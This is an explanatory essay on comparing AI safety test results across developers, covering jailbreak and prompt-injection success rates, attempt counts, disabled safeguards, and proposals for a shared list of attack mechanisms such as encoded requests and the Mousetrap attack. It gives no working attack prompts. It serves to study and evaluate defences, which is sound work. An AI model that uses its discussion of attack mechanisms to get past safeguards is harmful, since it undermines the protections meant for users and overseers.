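Developers publish attack results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks at release. Most of these results compare a model with the same company's earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the model had the company's most robust safeguards to date. Either statement could be true even if the company's models were less safe than its competitors'.

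Each company also uses its own attacker. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, while Google's 16 agents succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 34% after 320. We can't conclude that GPT-5.6 is more secure, because the scenarios and number of attempts differed, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

Comparison is even harder when companies report attack success rates for only one number of attempts. Gray Swan's percentages are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on chemical weapons could rise to as much as 13% after 10 attempts and 76% after 100, and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% to as much as 44% and 99.7%. The rates would reach these limits only if every goal were equally hard. Two equally secure models could therefore have reported rates of 2% for one attempt and 50% for 100.

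Rankings also depend on which safeguards were on during the test. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its additional production safeguards, and Google switched off Gemini's filters for its 16-agent attack. This is reasonable for studying the model itself, but comparing either result with another company's test of a finished product would make Opus 5.5 or Gemini look worse than it is.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports "No critical-severity jailbreak found", a result that is even harder to compare because it depends on how hard people looked and on what Anthropic counts as critical. Davies says his team at AISI found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, so another company's failure to find one may be evidence of a weaker search.

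Figures from different companies are comparable when one tester ran the same attacks on all the models, with the same goals, judge and number of attempts, and with the models' safeguards in the same state. Tests by FAR.AI and Gray Swan come closest to meeting these conditions. A company's comparison of its own successive models can also be informative if the company did not train the newer model on the attacks in the test.

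### Would an agreed list of attacks help?

MLCommons is trying to standardise attacks by mechanism (the way they get past a model's safeguards), with at least one attack for each mechanism. Mechanisms should go out of date more slowly than particular prompts. Timm and colleagues adapted their techniques because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate online, but expected the ideas behind those prompts to still work in a new form.

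If every leaderboard used the same list of attack mechanisms, two rankings could no longer differ because only one included, for example, encoded requests. Readers could also see which mechanisms a test left out. Buyers could compare models on the mechanisms that matter to them, and a company could not improve its position by choosing a test that omits the attacks its model handles badly.

Testers who agreed on a shared list of attack techniques would still have to agree on how to combine them. In FAR.AI's tests, random and expert combinations used the same 67 techniques, yet 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert ones were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro under random search, but only 1.7 times as many with the expert's choices.

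They would also have to agree on the code, because one implementation of an attack can be much weaker than another, as the tests of image classifiers showed. Testing only one attack per mechanism is also risky, because a model that resists that attack may not resist others that use the same mechanism. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success rates on one model or subject but not on another.

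An agreed list of attacks would not remove differences in the goals, the judge, the number of attempts, or the version of the model and its safeguards. It also could not cover attack mechanisms that nobody has published. Companies could train their models specifically to resist the listed attacks, unless the exact attacks stayed secret, as those of MLCommons do.

Finally, testers who use the same attacks could still rank models differently because they combine the results differently. A leaderboard that averages across attack mechanisms would put GPT-OSS-120B near the top, while one that scores each model on the mechanism it handles worst would put it much lower because of its weakness to the Mousetrap attack.
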